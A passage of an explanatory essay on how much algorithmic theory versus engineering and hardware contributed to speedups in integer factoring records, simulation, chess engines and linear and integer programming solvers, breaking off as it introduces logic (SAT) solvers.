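No factoring method for ordinary computers has improved on the power of 1/3 since the early 1990s, but the record grew from 130 digits in 1996 to 250 in 2020. That is about 5 digits a year, close to the rate in Grace's series. By the formula, factoring the 250-digit number takes about a million times as much work as factoring the 130-digit one.

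Much of that work came from spending more on computing. Grace found that the computation behind each record, roughly adjusted for processor speed, had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990. The record alone therefore can't measure algorithmic progress, because a team can break it by running the same program with a larger budget.

Engineering also contributed. The choice of polynomial affects how often the numbers are smooth, and nobody has a formula for the best one. The 1996 team picked theirs from 14 candidates after extensive sieving experiments. In the 862-bit computation of 2026, the search for a polynomial took 643 GPU-days, about 13% of the total.

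The 250-digit factoring record of 2020 was set with CADO-NFS, an open-source number field sieve program. According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the computation took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core), with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for solving the equations. Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reports that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team, expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computing time. That would be about 8,100 core-years.

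Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on September 3, 2026. He used the same method and a heavily optimized version of CADO-NFS, with the computationally heavy stages moved to GPUs. Cognition's AI coding agent, Devin, helped write and optimize the GPU code, tune the parameters and organize the runs. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, sieving produced 13.85 billion usable pairs, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the resulting system of equations had 656 million rows. The whole computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000.

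If Thomé's estimate is right, one GPU did the work of roughly 600 of the 2020 cores. But a GPU costs far more than a core, so money is the better measure, and Lu put the cost of sieving at about a tenth of the previous public state of the art. That saving came from both the implementation and its fit to the hardware, and part of it may reflect newer chips. Lu said that it involved no new mathematical attack.

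Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the help of the company's AI, Claude (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis also used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The number field sieve formula predicts that RSA-896 needs 2.6 times as much computation as RSA-260. The actual ratio was about 2.2, as one would expect from two similar adaptations of the same method. In November, Lu factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors such records, classes all three results as faster engineering.

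Theory accounts for none of the improvement in factoring between 2020 and September 2026, but for a large share of the improvement since the quadratic sieve. Combining the 410-fold theoretical gain at 862 bits with the tenfold engineering gain gives a theory share of 72%, and using the 60,000-fold figure instead raises it to 83%. Both shares are probably too high, because they leave out most of the engineering done on the number field sieve between 1990 and 2020.

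Factoring methods may continue to get cheaper. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys in November 2026.

### Simulation

Simulation has some of the largest claimed gains from algorithms. Economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes two such claims. Over 25 years, hardware made solving sparse linear systems 10⁴ times faster and software made it 10⁶ times faster. Over 30 years, hardware sped up N-body problems by a factor of 10⁷ and software by a factor of 10¹⁰. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about 60% of the total gain in both cases.

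A sparse linear system is a large set of equations with only a few unknowns in each. Engineers produce such systems when they divide an object into small cells and relate, for example, each cell's temperature to its neighbours' temperatures. A cube with n cells along each side has n³ unknowns. Solving for them by elimination, the school method of removing one unknown at a time, takes about n⁷ steps even when the program exploits the grid's regular layout.

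Another approach starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts each cell to fit its neighbours. Each sweep takes little computation, but information moves only one cell at a time, so errors that stretch across the cube shrink slowly. In 1950 David Young showed that overshooting each adjustment by a calculated amount cuts the work to about n⁴ log n.

Multigrid methods, which Achi Brandt and others developed in the 1970s, need only about n³ steps. A few sweeps remove the short-range errors. The program then copies the remaining error to a grid with cells twice as wide, where the error spans fewer cells and shrinks faster. The program repeats this on coarser and coarser grids, then carries the corrections back to the fine one.

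With 64 cells per side, going from n⁷ to n³ is a gain of about 17 million times, ignoring constants. New mathematics could therefore account for the whole claimed 10⁶-fold gain even at this modest size. But the starting point matters a lot here too. Young's method alone contributes a factor of about 44,000 and multigrid the remaining 400 or so, so a comparison that begins after 1950 credits theory with much less.

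N-body simulations compute how a large number of objects, such as stars, move under each other's pull. Computing the pull between every pair of n objects separately takes about n² steps for each moment of simulated time. The fast multipole method, which Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin published in 1987, takes a number of steps proportional to n. It groups the objects into boxes, summarizes each box's pull on distant objects with a short series, and merges the summaries of small boxes into summaries of larger ones. Greengard and Rokhlin proved a limit on the error, and adding terms to the series reduces it.

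Going from n² to n gives at most a millionfold gain for a million stars. A gain of 10¹⁰ from this change alone would require at least ten billion stars, and more because the fast method has a larger constant. Unless the claim refers to simulations of that size, several of its ten orders of magnitude must have come from other sources, perhaps from heuristics such as taking longer time steps for slow-moving stars.

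Grace cites a similar claim for simulations of spin systems, which model magnets as many tiny interacting arrows. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers improved these simulations by three orders of magnitude, and "theoretical insights and algorithmic advances" improved them by another seven. Some of the algorithmic gain probably came from cluster methods, which flip whole groups of arrows while keeping the correct probabilities. Flipping one arrow at a time changes the system very slowly near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism.

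Multigrid, fast multipole and cluster methods all depend on identifiable mathematics, so they count as theory under the broad definition. The narrow definition excludes them because they give approximate answers. These cases are weak evidence about algorithms in general. The spin-system claim and Grace's physics series come from the same 2004 report, which argued for more support for large simulations, a purpose that favored striking examples.

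### Chess

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Grace estimates that hardware supplied roughly half of that. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many points a faster computer adds. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had copies of his program Belle play each other while searching to different depths. Each extra level of moves took about six times as much computation and added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger programs.

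A change of test machine in 2008 gave another estimate of hardware's contribution. The Swedish Chess Computer Association doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system, and programs gained 120 points on average. Grace subtracted estimates for the cores and the operating system, which left 0 to 30 points for the doubling of speed. Chess programmers' usual rule of thumb is 60 points per doubling. If processor speeds doubled every two years, these two figures imply that hardware contributed between 0 and 30 of the 50 points gained each year.

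Running chess engines of different ages on equal hardware isolates the gains from software. On one rating list, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, scored 2,892 and its successor Rybka 4.1 scored 3,102 on equivalent machines. At those ratings, the newer version should score 77% against the older one. By the programmers' rule of thumb, an 11-fold faster computer would give the same improvement.

The improvement between the Rybka versions could have come from search (which moves the engine looks at and how deeply), evaluation (how it scores a position), tuning (setting the many numbers that control both) or faster code. The rating difference measures their combined effect. These factors also interact, since a more accurate evaluation makes it safer to search fewer moves.

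Search has one major theoretical result, alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. With 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight moves ahead means examining about 2 trillion final positions. If the engine tries the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning provably cuts this to about 3 million. But programmers were using alpha-beta by the 1960s, so it can explain little of the later growth in ratings.

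Later search improvements were mostly heuristics, such as looking less deeply at moves that seem unpromising. Evaluation moved from hand-written rules to small neural networks, which the leading engine Stockfish adopted in 2020. Developers tune engines by running large numbers of test games and keeping the changes that win more often. Robert Houdart, who wrote the engine Houdini, credited one open-source engine for "search and evaluation techniques" and Stockfish for inspiring the way Houdini uses several processors. That account includes no theorems, and theory's share of chess progress since the 1970s is probably close to zero under either definition.

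### Why records look smooth

Grace found that chess, Go and factoring improved fairly steadily on a scale of a few years. Asymptotic records show a very different pattern. In factoring, the power of ln N in the exponent of the fastest practical method's running time dropped from 1/2 to 1/3 and has stayed there for over three decades.

The records differ partly because they measure different things. An asymptotic record excludes constant factors, so thirty years of better code leave it unchanged, while a benchmark record includes all those small gains, along with the effects of faster hardware and larger budgets.

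Theoretical advances also tend to show up gradually in the benchmark, because people switch to a new method at about the problem size where it starts to beat the old one, when its advantage is still small. The number field sieve took over when its predicted advantage was a factor close to 1, and that factor then grew as the numbers being factored got larger.

The units also make jumps look smaller. At around 260 digits, a tenfold gain in factoring efficiency adds only about 24 digits to the record, less than the usual trend adds in five years. Elo ratings compress gains too, since each doubling of speed adds a roughly constant or falling number of points. Averages can also hide jumps. The logic solvers' average improvement combined problems that became hardly any easier in two years with others that became far easier.

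Sudden improvements in benchmark records need not come from theory. Two chess rating lists show a large jump in 2008, when a new version of Rybka appeared. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest to 15%, when everyone else was at about 25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by Grace, attributed this to a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs" of a well-established method, followed by months of trying tricks. Steady progress in the past also doesn't guarantee steady progress in the future. Go programs had gained about a stone a year for three decades when Grace wrote, and in 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional player without a handicap.

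### Hanson's puzzle

When Hanson read a draft of Grace's findings, he noticed that algorithms seemed to improve at well within a factor of two of the rate for hardware. He found the similarity odd because hardware comes from huge companies with closely coordinated research, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy each other.

If algorithms improve only because researchers think of better ideas, and programmers adopt those ideas quickly, the similar rates are a coincidence. Some improvements do happen this way. For example, nobody needed a faster computer to find or use Kadane's algorithm for the maximum subarray problem.

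Hanson favoured the explanation that hardware gains drive algorithmic gains. There may always be plenty of decent ideas, most of which need too much computation to explore until computers get faster. This fits well with chess tuning, where cheaper computing allows more test games, and with the search for good polynomials in factoring. It fits badly with theorems, because published improvements in asymptotic complexity peaked in the 1970s, by Sherry and Thompson's count, and then slowed during decades of rapid hardware growth.

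In a later addition to the post, Hanson suggested that people may already know better algorithms but be unable to use them on small machines because of their higher overhead. The number field sieve is an example, and some efficiency gains in AI likewise appear only at large scale. This mechanism alone can make algorithms and hardware improve at equal rates. Suppose a method that takes n steps replaces one that takes n², and people always solve the largest problem that fits into an hour. A computer 10 times faster can then handle inputs 10 times larger. The new method's advantage over the old one is n²/n = n, so it also grows 10-fold. Measured at the largest feasible size, algorithmic progress would exactly match hardware progress even if nobody had a new idea after the switch.

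Algorithmic gains do not always grow at the same rate as hardware. If the old method took n³ steps, the gain would grow twice as fast as hardware on a logarithmic scale, and in factoring it grows more slowly than hardware. But the mechanism explains why the two rates should be linked.

Hanson's preferred explanation is that hardware gains drive algorithmic gains. If so, progress on sequential algorithms should have slowed since about the mid-2000s, when improvement in single processors slowed, and progress on parallel algorithms should have continued, because parallel hardware has kept growing. Tontici found that parallel improvements have outnumbered sequential ones, as expected, but the change began in the 1980s, when single processors were still getting faster quickly. Hanson also concluded that, if hardware is the driver, governments should subsidize hardware research over algorithm research,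 and self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains.

The match Hanson saw between algorithmic and hardware progress may also need less explanation than he thought. Rates of improvement varied enormously among Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families, so the average can be close to the hardware rate or far from it, depending on which problems one charts.

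## Old and new optimization solvers on the same machine

Optimization software allows a cleaner comparison than records in factoring or chess, because old versions are still available. Researchers can run a solver from 1991 and one from 2007 on the same computer and the same problems, so faster chips and larger budgets cannot affect the result. The measured gain still combines theory, heuristics and implementation, but the developers have described much of what they added and when.

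### Linear programs

A linear program asks for the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear. Suppose a workshop earns $5 on each toy train and $4 on each toy boat. A train takes 6 minutes to cut and 1 minute to paint, a boat takes 4 minutes and 2 minutes, and the workshop has 24 minutes for cutting and 6 for painting. With x trains and y boats, the problem is:

maximize 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

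The possible plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), and the best plan is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Here it can go from $0 at (0, 0) to $20 at (4, 0) and then to $21 at (3, 1.5), where it stops because both neighbouring corners are less profitable. In a problem with a million variables, each move requires solving large systems of equations, so the speed of simplex depends heavily on the linear algebra.

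In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, whereas simplex can take exponential time. The number of steps still depends on how many digits the input numbers have, a practical drawback that a proof by an OpenAI model removed in theory in November 2026. The method starts with a huge ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, that must contain any solution, and checks whether its centre satisfies the constraints. If the centre violates one, the method discards the half on the wrong side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half.

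With n variables, each step of the ellipsoid method multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(n+1))). For 1,000 variables, that can mean shrinking it by only about 0.05% per step, so halving the volume can take roughly 1,400 steps. The shrinkage depends on the geometry of ellipsoids and very little on the problem, so easy problems hardly benefit. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, writes that people quickly stopped using the method for practical computation. It made no commercial solver faster, although going from exponential to polynomial time is the kind of improvement that produces the largest gains in counts of theorems.

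Narendra Karmarkar's method of 1984 had a much better polynomial bound and also worked in practice. It moves through the inside of the region instead of along its edges, and researchers soon connected it with older work by Fiacco and McCormick on logarithmic barriers. In the workshop example, a barrier method would maximize

5x + 4y + μ[ln(24 − 6x − 4y) + ln(6 − x − 2y) + ln x + ln y]

The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as a plan approaches any of the limits, which keeps the search inside the region. The solver then reduces μ step by step towards zero, and the best plan moves towards the corner at (3, 1.5). Each step requires solving a big system of equations, but a few dozen steps are usually enough even for very large problems.

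AT&T's attempt to sell Karmarkar's breakthrough as a system named KORBX largely failed. The barrier programs that succeeded in the early 1990s combined his work with older barrier ideas. The competition also revived work on simplex, which most people in the field had considered finished. Bixby credits Karmarkar's paper with some of the early development of CPLEX, a commercial solver first released in 1988. Log shares cannot measure this indirect effect of a theorem.

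### A 3,300-fold gain and a 43-million-fold claim

Robert Bixby co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its later rival Gurobi, so he had access to the old programs and a stake in the result. He found that from 1988 to 2004 algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster on linear programs and machines became about 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 5.28 million times. (His table prints the product as 3,300 × 2,000, but its total matches 1,600.) On a log scale, algorithms contributed 52% of the combined speedup.

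For each problem, Bixby counted the fastest of three methods: barrier, simplex, and dual simplex, a variant that approaches the best plan from outside the permitted region. The measured progress therefore includes gains from having more methods to choose from. By the end of the period, the original simplex method was rarely the fastest. Bixby lists better rules for choosing each move in dual simplex and much faster linear algebra for problems whose tables consist mostly of zeros among the most important advances.

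A comparison from 1986 suggests how much implementation alone could matter. LINDO, a solver for personal computers, was about 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver. Bixby estimates that LINDO's machine was 15 times slower than the mainframe, which leaves a difference of about 11-fold between the programs.

The US President's science advisers made a much larger claim in their 2010 report, *Designing a Digital Future*. They cited a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The advisers credited the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin.

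The figures match a test that Bixby (2015) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a measured speedup of about 43,500 times from the first version to the last. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 for the slower machines of 1988 gives 82 years, so that figure is almost certainly an extrapolation.

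Sherry and Thompson objected that the figure comes from only one model. On the question-and-answer page *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, one respondent complained that people repeat the number without its context. The advisers called it "just one example". Bixby's average improvement for linear programs over a similar period was 3,300-fold, so this model improved about 13 times as much as the average.

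The example is also weak evidence for the value of new theory, because all three versions solved the model with Dantzig's simplex method of 1947. Theory contributed nothing to the 43,500 under the narrow definition, though it probably contributed something under the broad one. For the improved linear algebra, Bixby cites a method by Gilbert and Peierls (1988) that factorizes a sparse matrix in time proportional to the arithmetic on its nonzero entries. Someone who didn't know that result could easily have written a program that spent most of its time processing zeros.

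### Branching, cuts and presolve

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The workshop's best plan included 1.5 boats, and nobody buys half a boat. Rounding down to 3 trains and 1 boat earns $19, but 4 trains and no boats earns $20. Solvers find such plans with branch-and-bound:

1. Ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the linear program. The answer is $21, so no whole-number plan can earn more than that.
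2. Split the problem on the number of boats. With 2 or more boats, the best plan is 2 trains and 2 boats, for $18. With 1 boat or fewer, it is 3.33 trains and 1 boat, for $20.67.
3. Keep the $18 plan, and split the fractional case on the number of trains. With 3 trains or fewer, the best plan earns $19. With 4 or more, it earns $20.
4. Stop, because no unexplored case remains that could earn more than $20.

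This took five linear programs. The number of cases can double with every whole-number variable, so branch-and-bound takes exponential time in the worst case.

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional plans without removing any whole-number plan. Adding one-eighth of the cutting constraint to one-quarter of the painting constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. In a whole-number plan, x + y is a whole number, so it can be at most 4. Once x + y ≤ 4 is added as a constraint, the best corner is 4 trains and no boats, and the solver finishes after solving two linear programs, without branching.

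Presolve simplifies a problem before the main computation starts. Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming*, give the example of three yes-or-no choices, where yes is 1 and no is 0, and three constraints that forbid each pair:

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

Presolve can replace the three constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 with the single constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. Both versions allow the same whole-number answers, but the original also allows setting all three variables to ½, for a total of 1.5, which the merged constraint rules out.

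Presolve sometimes makes an otherwise impossible problem trivial. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which branch-and-bound made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million cases. He reduced the difficulty to maximizing x + y under a constraint like 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are whole numbers that may be negative. Branching on x only pushes y in the opposite direction, and branching on y does the same to x, so the search can go on forever. But 2x + 2y is always even, so presolve can lower the limit from 1 to 0, and the solver then finishes immediately.

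### The theory that waited until 1998

In late 2007 Bixby compiled the twelve versions of CPLEX that could handle integer programs, from version 1.2 of 1991 to version 11, and ran each on 1,892 real-world models on identical machines. He limited each run to 30,000 seconds, a little over 8 hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, he computed the ratio of their running times on every model that at least one of them had solved, then took the geometric mean of the ratios. Multiplying the eleven means gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times.

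The 1994 release was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor, mainly because dual simplex, which Lemke had proposed in 1954, had matured. Version 6.5, released in 1998, was more than 10 times faster than the version before it. The other nine steps averaged a speedup of about 2 times each.

Bixby attributes the 1998 jump to a backlog of about thirty years of unused research. Ralph Gomory had published general methods for generating cutting planes in the late 1950s, and researchers such as Edmonds, Padberg and Balas had added a large body of theory in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1983 and 1987, two research teams modified commercial solvers to show that cutting planes and presolve could solve real problems that had looked intractable. But the vendors' standard products still relied mostly on the branch-and-bound methods of the 1970s.

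The CPLEX developers tried to include as many of these ideas as they could in version 6.5. Bixby's list for the new generation of solvers includes nine families of cutting planes, a dozen heuristics for finding a first good plan, many small presolve ideas, and better rules for choosing where to branch. On one supply-chain model, the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 cases. The 2007 version added 215 cuts and examined only 12.

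If the total gain is 29,530-fold, a 10-fold gain is about 22% of it on a log scale. The release contained heuristics and programming work as well as theory, and the other ten steps contained theory as well as engineering, so theory's share of progress in integer programming could be higher or lower than 22%. If the 1994 release also counts as old theory put to use, the two releases together account for 39%.

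The cutting planes count as theory under the broad definition, because each family rests on a proof that its cuts never remove a valid plan, and engineers could hardly have added the cuts safely without those proofs. They don't count under the narrow definition, because integer programming still takes exponential time in the worst case even with them.

But the theory had been available for decades without making commercial solvers much faster. Until the early 1990s, researchers thought general-purpose cuts were mostly of theoretical interest. Then, in the mid-1990s, Balas, Ceria, Cornuéjols and Natraj got striking results by using Gomory's cuts inside branch-and-bound. A useful solver also needed rules for choosing among thousands of possible cuts, protection against rounding errors, and a dual simplex program that could quickly update the previous solution after each new cut. The cuts and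 these other components reinforce each other, so theory's share of the speedup again depends on the order in which we count them.

Hardware also mattered. In the 1960s, one early solver stored its search on magnetic tape, which forced it to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. Bixby writes that the larger machines of the 1970s let people try ideas that had been unworkable before, as we would expect from Hanson's explanation of why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. That explanation does not account for the next two decades, when computers kept getting faster but the theory went unused.

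### Why another comparison found only 68-fold

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11 and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9. Bixby's figure for the same two versions is more than 400 times larger. The underlying data were probably almost the same, since Lodi also used a limit of 30,000 seconds and counted solved problems on 1,852 models, the number Bixby gives in his 2015 account of the test.

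The 30,000-second time limit lowers Lodi's result. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of the 1,852 models, and CPLEX 11 solved 67.1%. When the old version doesn't finish, the comparison counts its time as 30,000 seconds, though the true time could be far longer. A model that the new version solves in 100 seconds can therefore show a speedup of at most 300 times. A directly measured average of 29,000 times would require nearly every model to go from timing out to being solved in about one second.

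Models that neither version solved lower Lodi's average of 67.9 further, because they count as no improvement. The average covers 1,734 models, but CPLEX 11 solved only about 1,243 of the 1,852. If the 1,734 models are all among the 1,852, and CPLEX 11 could solve nearly everything that CPLEX 1.2 could, about 490 models in the average have a ratio of 1. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 360.

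The rest of the difference comes from how Bixby chained the ratios. Bixby left out models that neither version in a pair had solved, so the set of models changed from step to step. If every step had used the same models, the intermediate times would have cancelled and the product would have equaled the direct comparison. Here is an invented example with two models and three versions.

| Recorded time | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
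|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Model Q | 30,000 s (unsolved) | 30,000 s (unsolved) | 300 s |

From version 1 to version 2, only model P counts, and its gain is 100-fold. From version 2 to version 3, P does not improve and Q improves 100-fold, so the geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total gain of 1,000-fold, although neither model shows more than a 100-fold gain and comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 100-fold.

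The chained figure could still be right. Version 2 may have sped up Q as much as it sped up P, for example from 30 million seconds to 300,000, without bringing it under the time limit. Chaining in effect assumes this, while the direct comparison assumes that Q didn't improve until somebody could solve it. The 67.9 is therefore best read as a low estimate for that set of models, while the 29,000 depends on unsolved models having improved as fast as solved ones. That assumption seems optimistic, because a new cut or heuristic often helps only one kind of problem.

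The difference between these estimates affects whether it is better to run a new solver on an old machine or an old solver on a new one. Bixby extended his series with a 38.6-fold gain in Gurobi from 2009 to 2015, for a total of more than 1.1 million since 1991. He concluded that a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine, which implies a hardware gain of around 2,800. Replacing Bixby's earlier 29,530 with Lodi's 67.9 lowers the algorithmic gain to about 2,600, which makes the two choices roughly equal.

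### Solvers from 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues tried to avoid these problems when they compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from around 2020. The 50-fold and 20-fold gains for integer programs, used at the start to illustrate log shares, come from their study. For each model, they used the fastest of several commercial solvers from each period, because the best solver varied greatly between models. They ran both generations on a modern computer and averaged only over models that both could solve within 24 hours.

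| | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Total | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 9× | 20× | 180× | 42% |
| Integer programs | 50× | 20× | 1,000× | 57% |

They estimated the hardware gain by running the same old program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine. The modern machine was 21 times faster on average for a barrier method, with a range from 16 to nearly 47, and about 20 times faster for a version of simplex.

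The 50-fold gain covers only 105 of the 339 integer models. In the newest set of test problems, none of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 models within a full day on the modern machine, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average for the same 149. Koch and colleagues left such models out of the average because the choice of time limit and penalty for unsolved models would determine the result, which they showed by computing the "speedup" on the 240 models in several ways.

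| How a timeout counts | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37× | 335× |
| As 10 times the limit | 226× | 1,647× |
| As 100 times the limit | 1,374× | 8,125× |

All six numbers describe the same software. Koch, Bixby and colleagues had earlier multiplied a 55,000-fold algorithmic gain for integer programming by the gain from hardware to get a combined speedup of about 100 million. To interpret such numbers, readers need to know at least as much about the scoring as about the solvers.

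Little of the 9-fold gain for linear programs came from new theory. Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress as "quite limited" and credit better handling of sparse data, highly optimized subroutines, better presolve and parallel barrier methods. Many individual methods did not get faster, but the best available choice did. Bixby likewise saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012. Part of the gain also came from using more of the machine, since the new solvers could use eight processor cores while most of the old ones used one.

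Solvers sped up more on larger problems. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on linear programs on average between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times faster on those with over 500,000 constraints. The first solution of zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables, took 139 days in 2009. About a decade later, newer software on a much larger machine solved it in 16.5 hours.

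For integer programs, the biggest gains came from examining fewer cases. Koch and colleagues list a few models that they timed with the old software on the Pentium III and the new software on the modern machine. The model mas76 went from 467,454 cases to 192,719 and became 57 times faster, not much more than the hardware alone would give. The model bell5 went from 687,056 cases to 915 and became 13,700 times faster.

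The methods behind such reductions mix theory and heuristics. They include new families of cuts, ways to recognize symmetric cases, and conflict analysis, a technique from logic solvers that records why a case failed so the solver can avoid similar ones. Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helps a smaller subset of models, but they give no breakdown by method, partly because vendors keep many methods secret. Progress seems to be continuing. *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (Clautiaux and Ljubić, 2025) reports that solvers now need only seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade ago.

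The 50-fold figure could overstate or understate what users gained. Vendors had tuned the newer solvers on some of the same test problems, which exaggerates the gain. But the average also leaves out every model that the old solvers couldn't solve and the new ones solve easily, which understates it.

### Switching off one component at a time

Bixby and his colleagues also disabled parts of CPLEX to find out which mattered most. Disabling presolve made the solver about 10 times slower on average, and only disabling cutting planes slowed it more. Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling repeated the tests on CPLEX 12.5 in 2013. According to Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues, these studies showed that presolve and cutting planes are by far the most important individual tools in modern integer programming.

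The effects of presolve and cuts overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied to give a combined gain of more than 100-fold. Presolve finds the merged constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 by searching for groups of choices that exclude each other, and solvers use the same search to generate one family of cutting planes. If the developer turns off merging in presolve, the cuts may add the missing constraint later, in which case the test shows little loss.

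Components also reinforce each other. If one presolve step removes a variable, another may be able to remove a constraint, which may allow more cuts. Koch and colleagues describe both effects and conclude that there is no easy and meaningful way to say how much each new feature contributed.

Even complete ablations would not show how solvers improved over time, because they compare the finished solver with one that lacks a component altogether, and commercial solvers had some presolve long before the big gains of 1998. From 1997 to 2002, CPLEX became about 12 times faster on integer programs in a test of 758 models, so most of the slowdown from removing all presolve and all cuts can't represent progress made in those years.

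Running times also vary by chance. Reordering a problem's constraints doesn't change the mathematics, but it can change the steps the solver takes and greatly alter its running time. Choosing test problems by how long the old solver took can therefore create a false gain, because some of them were slow only by bad luck. Achterberg and Wunderling proposed a way to analyse benchmarks that avoids this bias. They found an average speedup of 4.7 times between CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 on 2,928 models, and up to 78.6 times on those that had been hard for the older version.

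A single component can be part theory and part engineering. To tighten a constraint, presolve needs limits on how large or small part of it can be. Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues explain that finding the best limits would require solving two integer programs per constraint, each as hard as the original problem. Even using linear programs instead is usually too slow. One compromise is to calculate the limits using only one other constraint, because a theoretical result makes that version solvable in O(n) steps. Gurobi's developers combine such results with practical rules, such as abandoning a search that takes too long. To limit rounding errors, they also refuse to multiply a constraint by more than 1,000 when cancelling terms.

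### Linear programming on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. GPUs work best on dense blocks of numbers, but simplex and barrier methods spend much of their time solving systems of equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero. First-order methods avoid solving those systems and only multiply the problem's matrix of coefficients by vectors, which a GPU's thousands of small processors can do in parallel.

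The most successful of them for linear programs is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. For a problem that minimizes the cost cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, it keeps a plan x and a list y with one price per constraint, and repeats two updates:

new x = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

new y = y + σ(b − A(2 × new x − x))

The plan moves towards whatever is cheap at the current prices. The price of a constraint then rises if the plan supplies too little and falls if it supplies too much. The numbers τ and σ set the step sizes, and the method converges if they are small enough. Each round takes far less computation than a step of a barrier method, but reaching a solution can take many thousands of rounds.

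Researchers at Google turned the method into a practical solver, PDLP, in 2021, and Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang published a GPU version in 2023. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's open-source cuOpt and the commercial solvers COPT and Gurobi also offered GPU versions.

Theory helped make the method competitive. The Google group and its collaborators proved that restarting it from an average of recent plans shrinks the error by a constant factor every fixed number of rounds. This result counts under the broad definition. By the usual worst-case standard, however, the method is a step backwards, like Sibeyn's algorithm for networks. The number of rounds depends on the problem and can be enormous, while barrier methods have a polynomial guarantee. On ordinary processors the method is usually slower than a good barrier program, so much of its advantage on GPUs comes from how well it suits the hardware.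 The solvers also rely on heuristics for rescaling the problem and adjusting the step sizes.

The benefit is smaller for integer programs. First-order methods typically stop at a less precise answer in the interior or on an edge of the region, but branch-and-bound needs an exact corner so that dual simplex can restart there after each split. Moving to a corner requires a simplex computation that is hard to run in parallel, and Bixby had already described it as a growing share of the time for barrier methods. He estimated that difficult linear programs block only about 2% of real-world integer programs, so the main obstacle for most unsolved ones is the number of cases, which a faster linear programming method would not remove.

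## Old and new logic solvers on old and new machines

Researchers have re-run old logic solvers as well as old optimization solvers, and one group also ran new solvers on a computer from 1999. The same group tested several solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the same plain style, without tricks for particular hardware. Comparing Knuth's programs gives a rough idea of how much a change of method helps before anyone tunes it.

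### Backtracking and clause learning

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether any way of setting a list of variables to true or false makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause gives several conditions, at least one of which must hold. In this example, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

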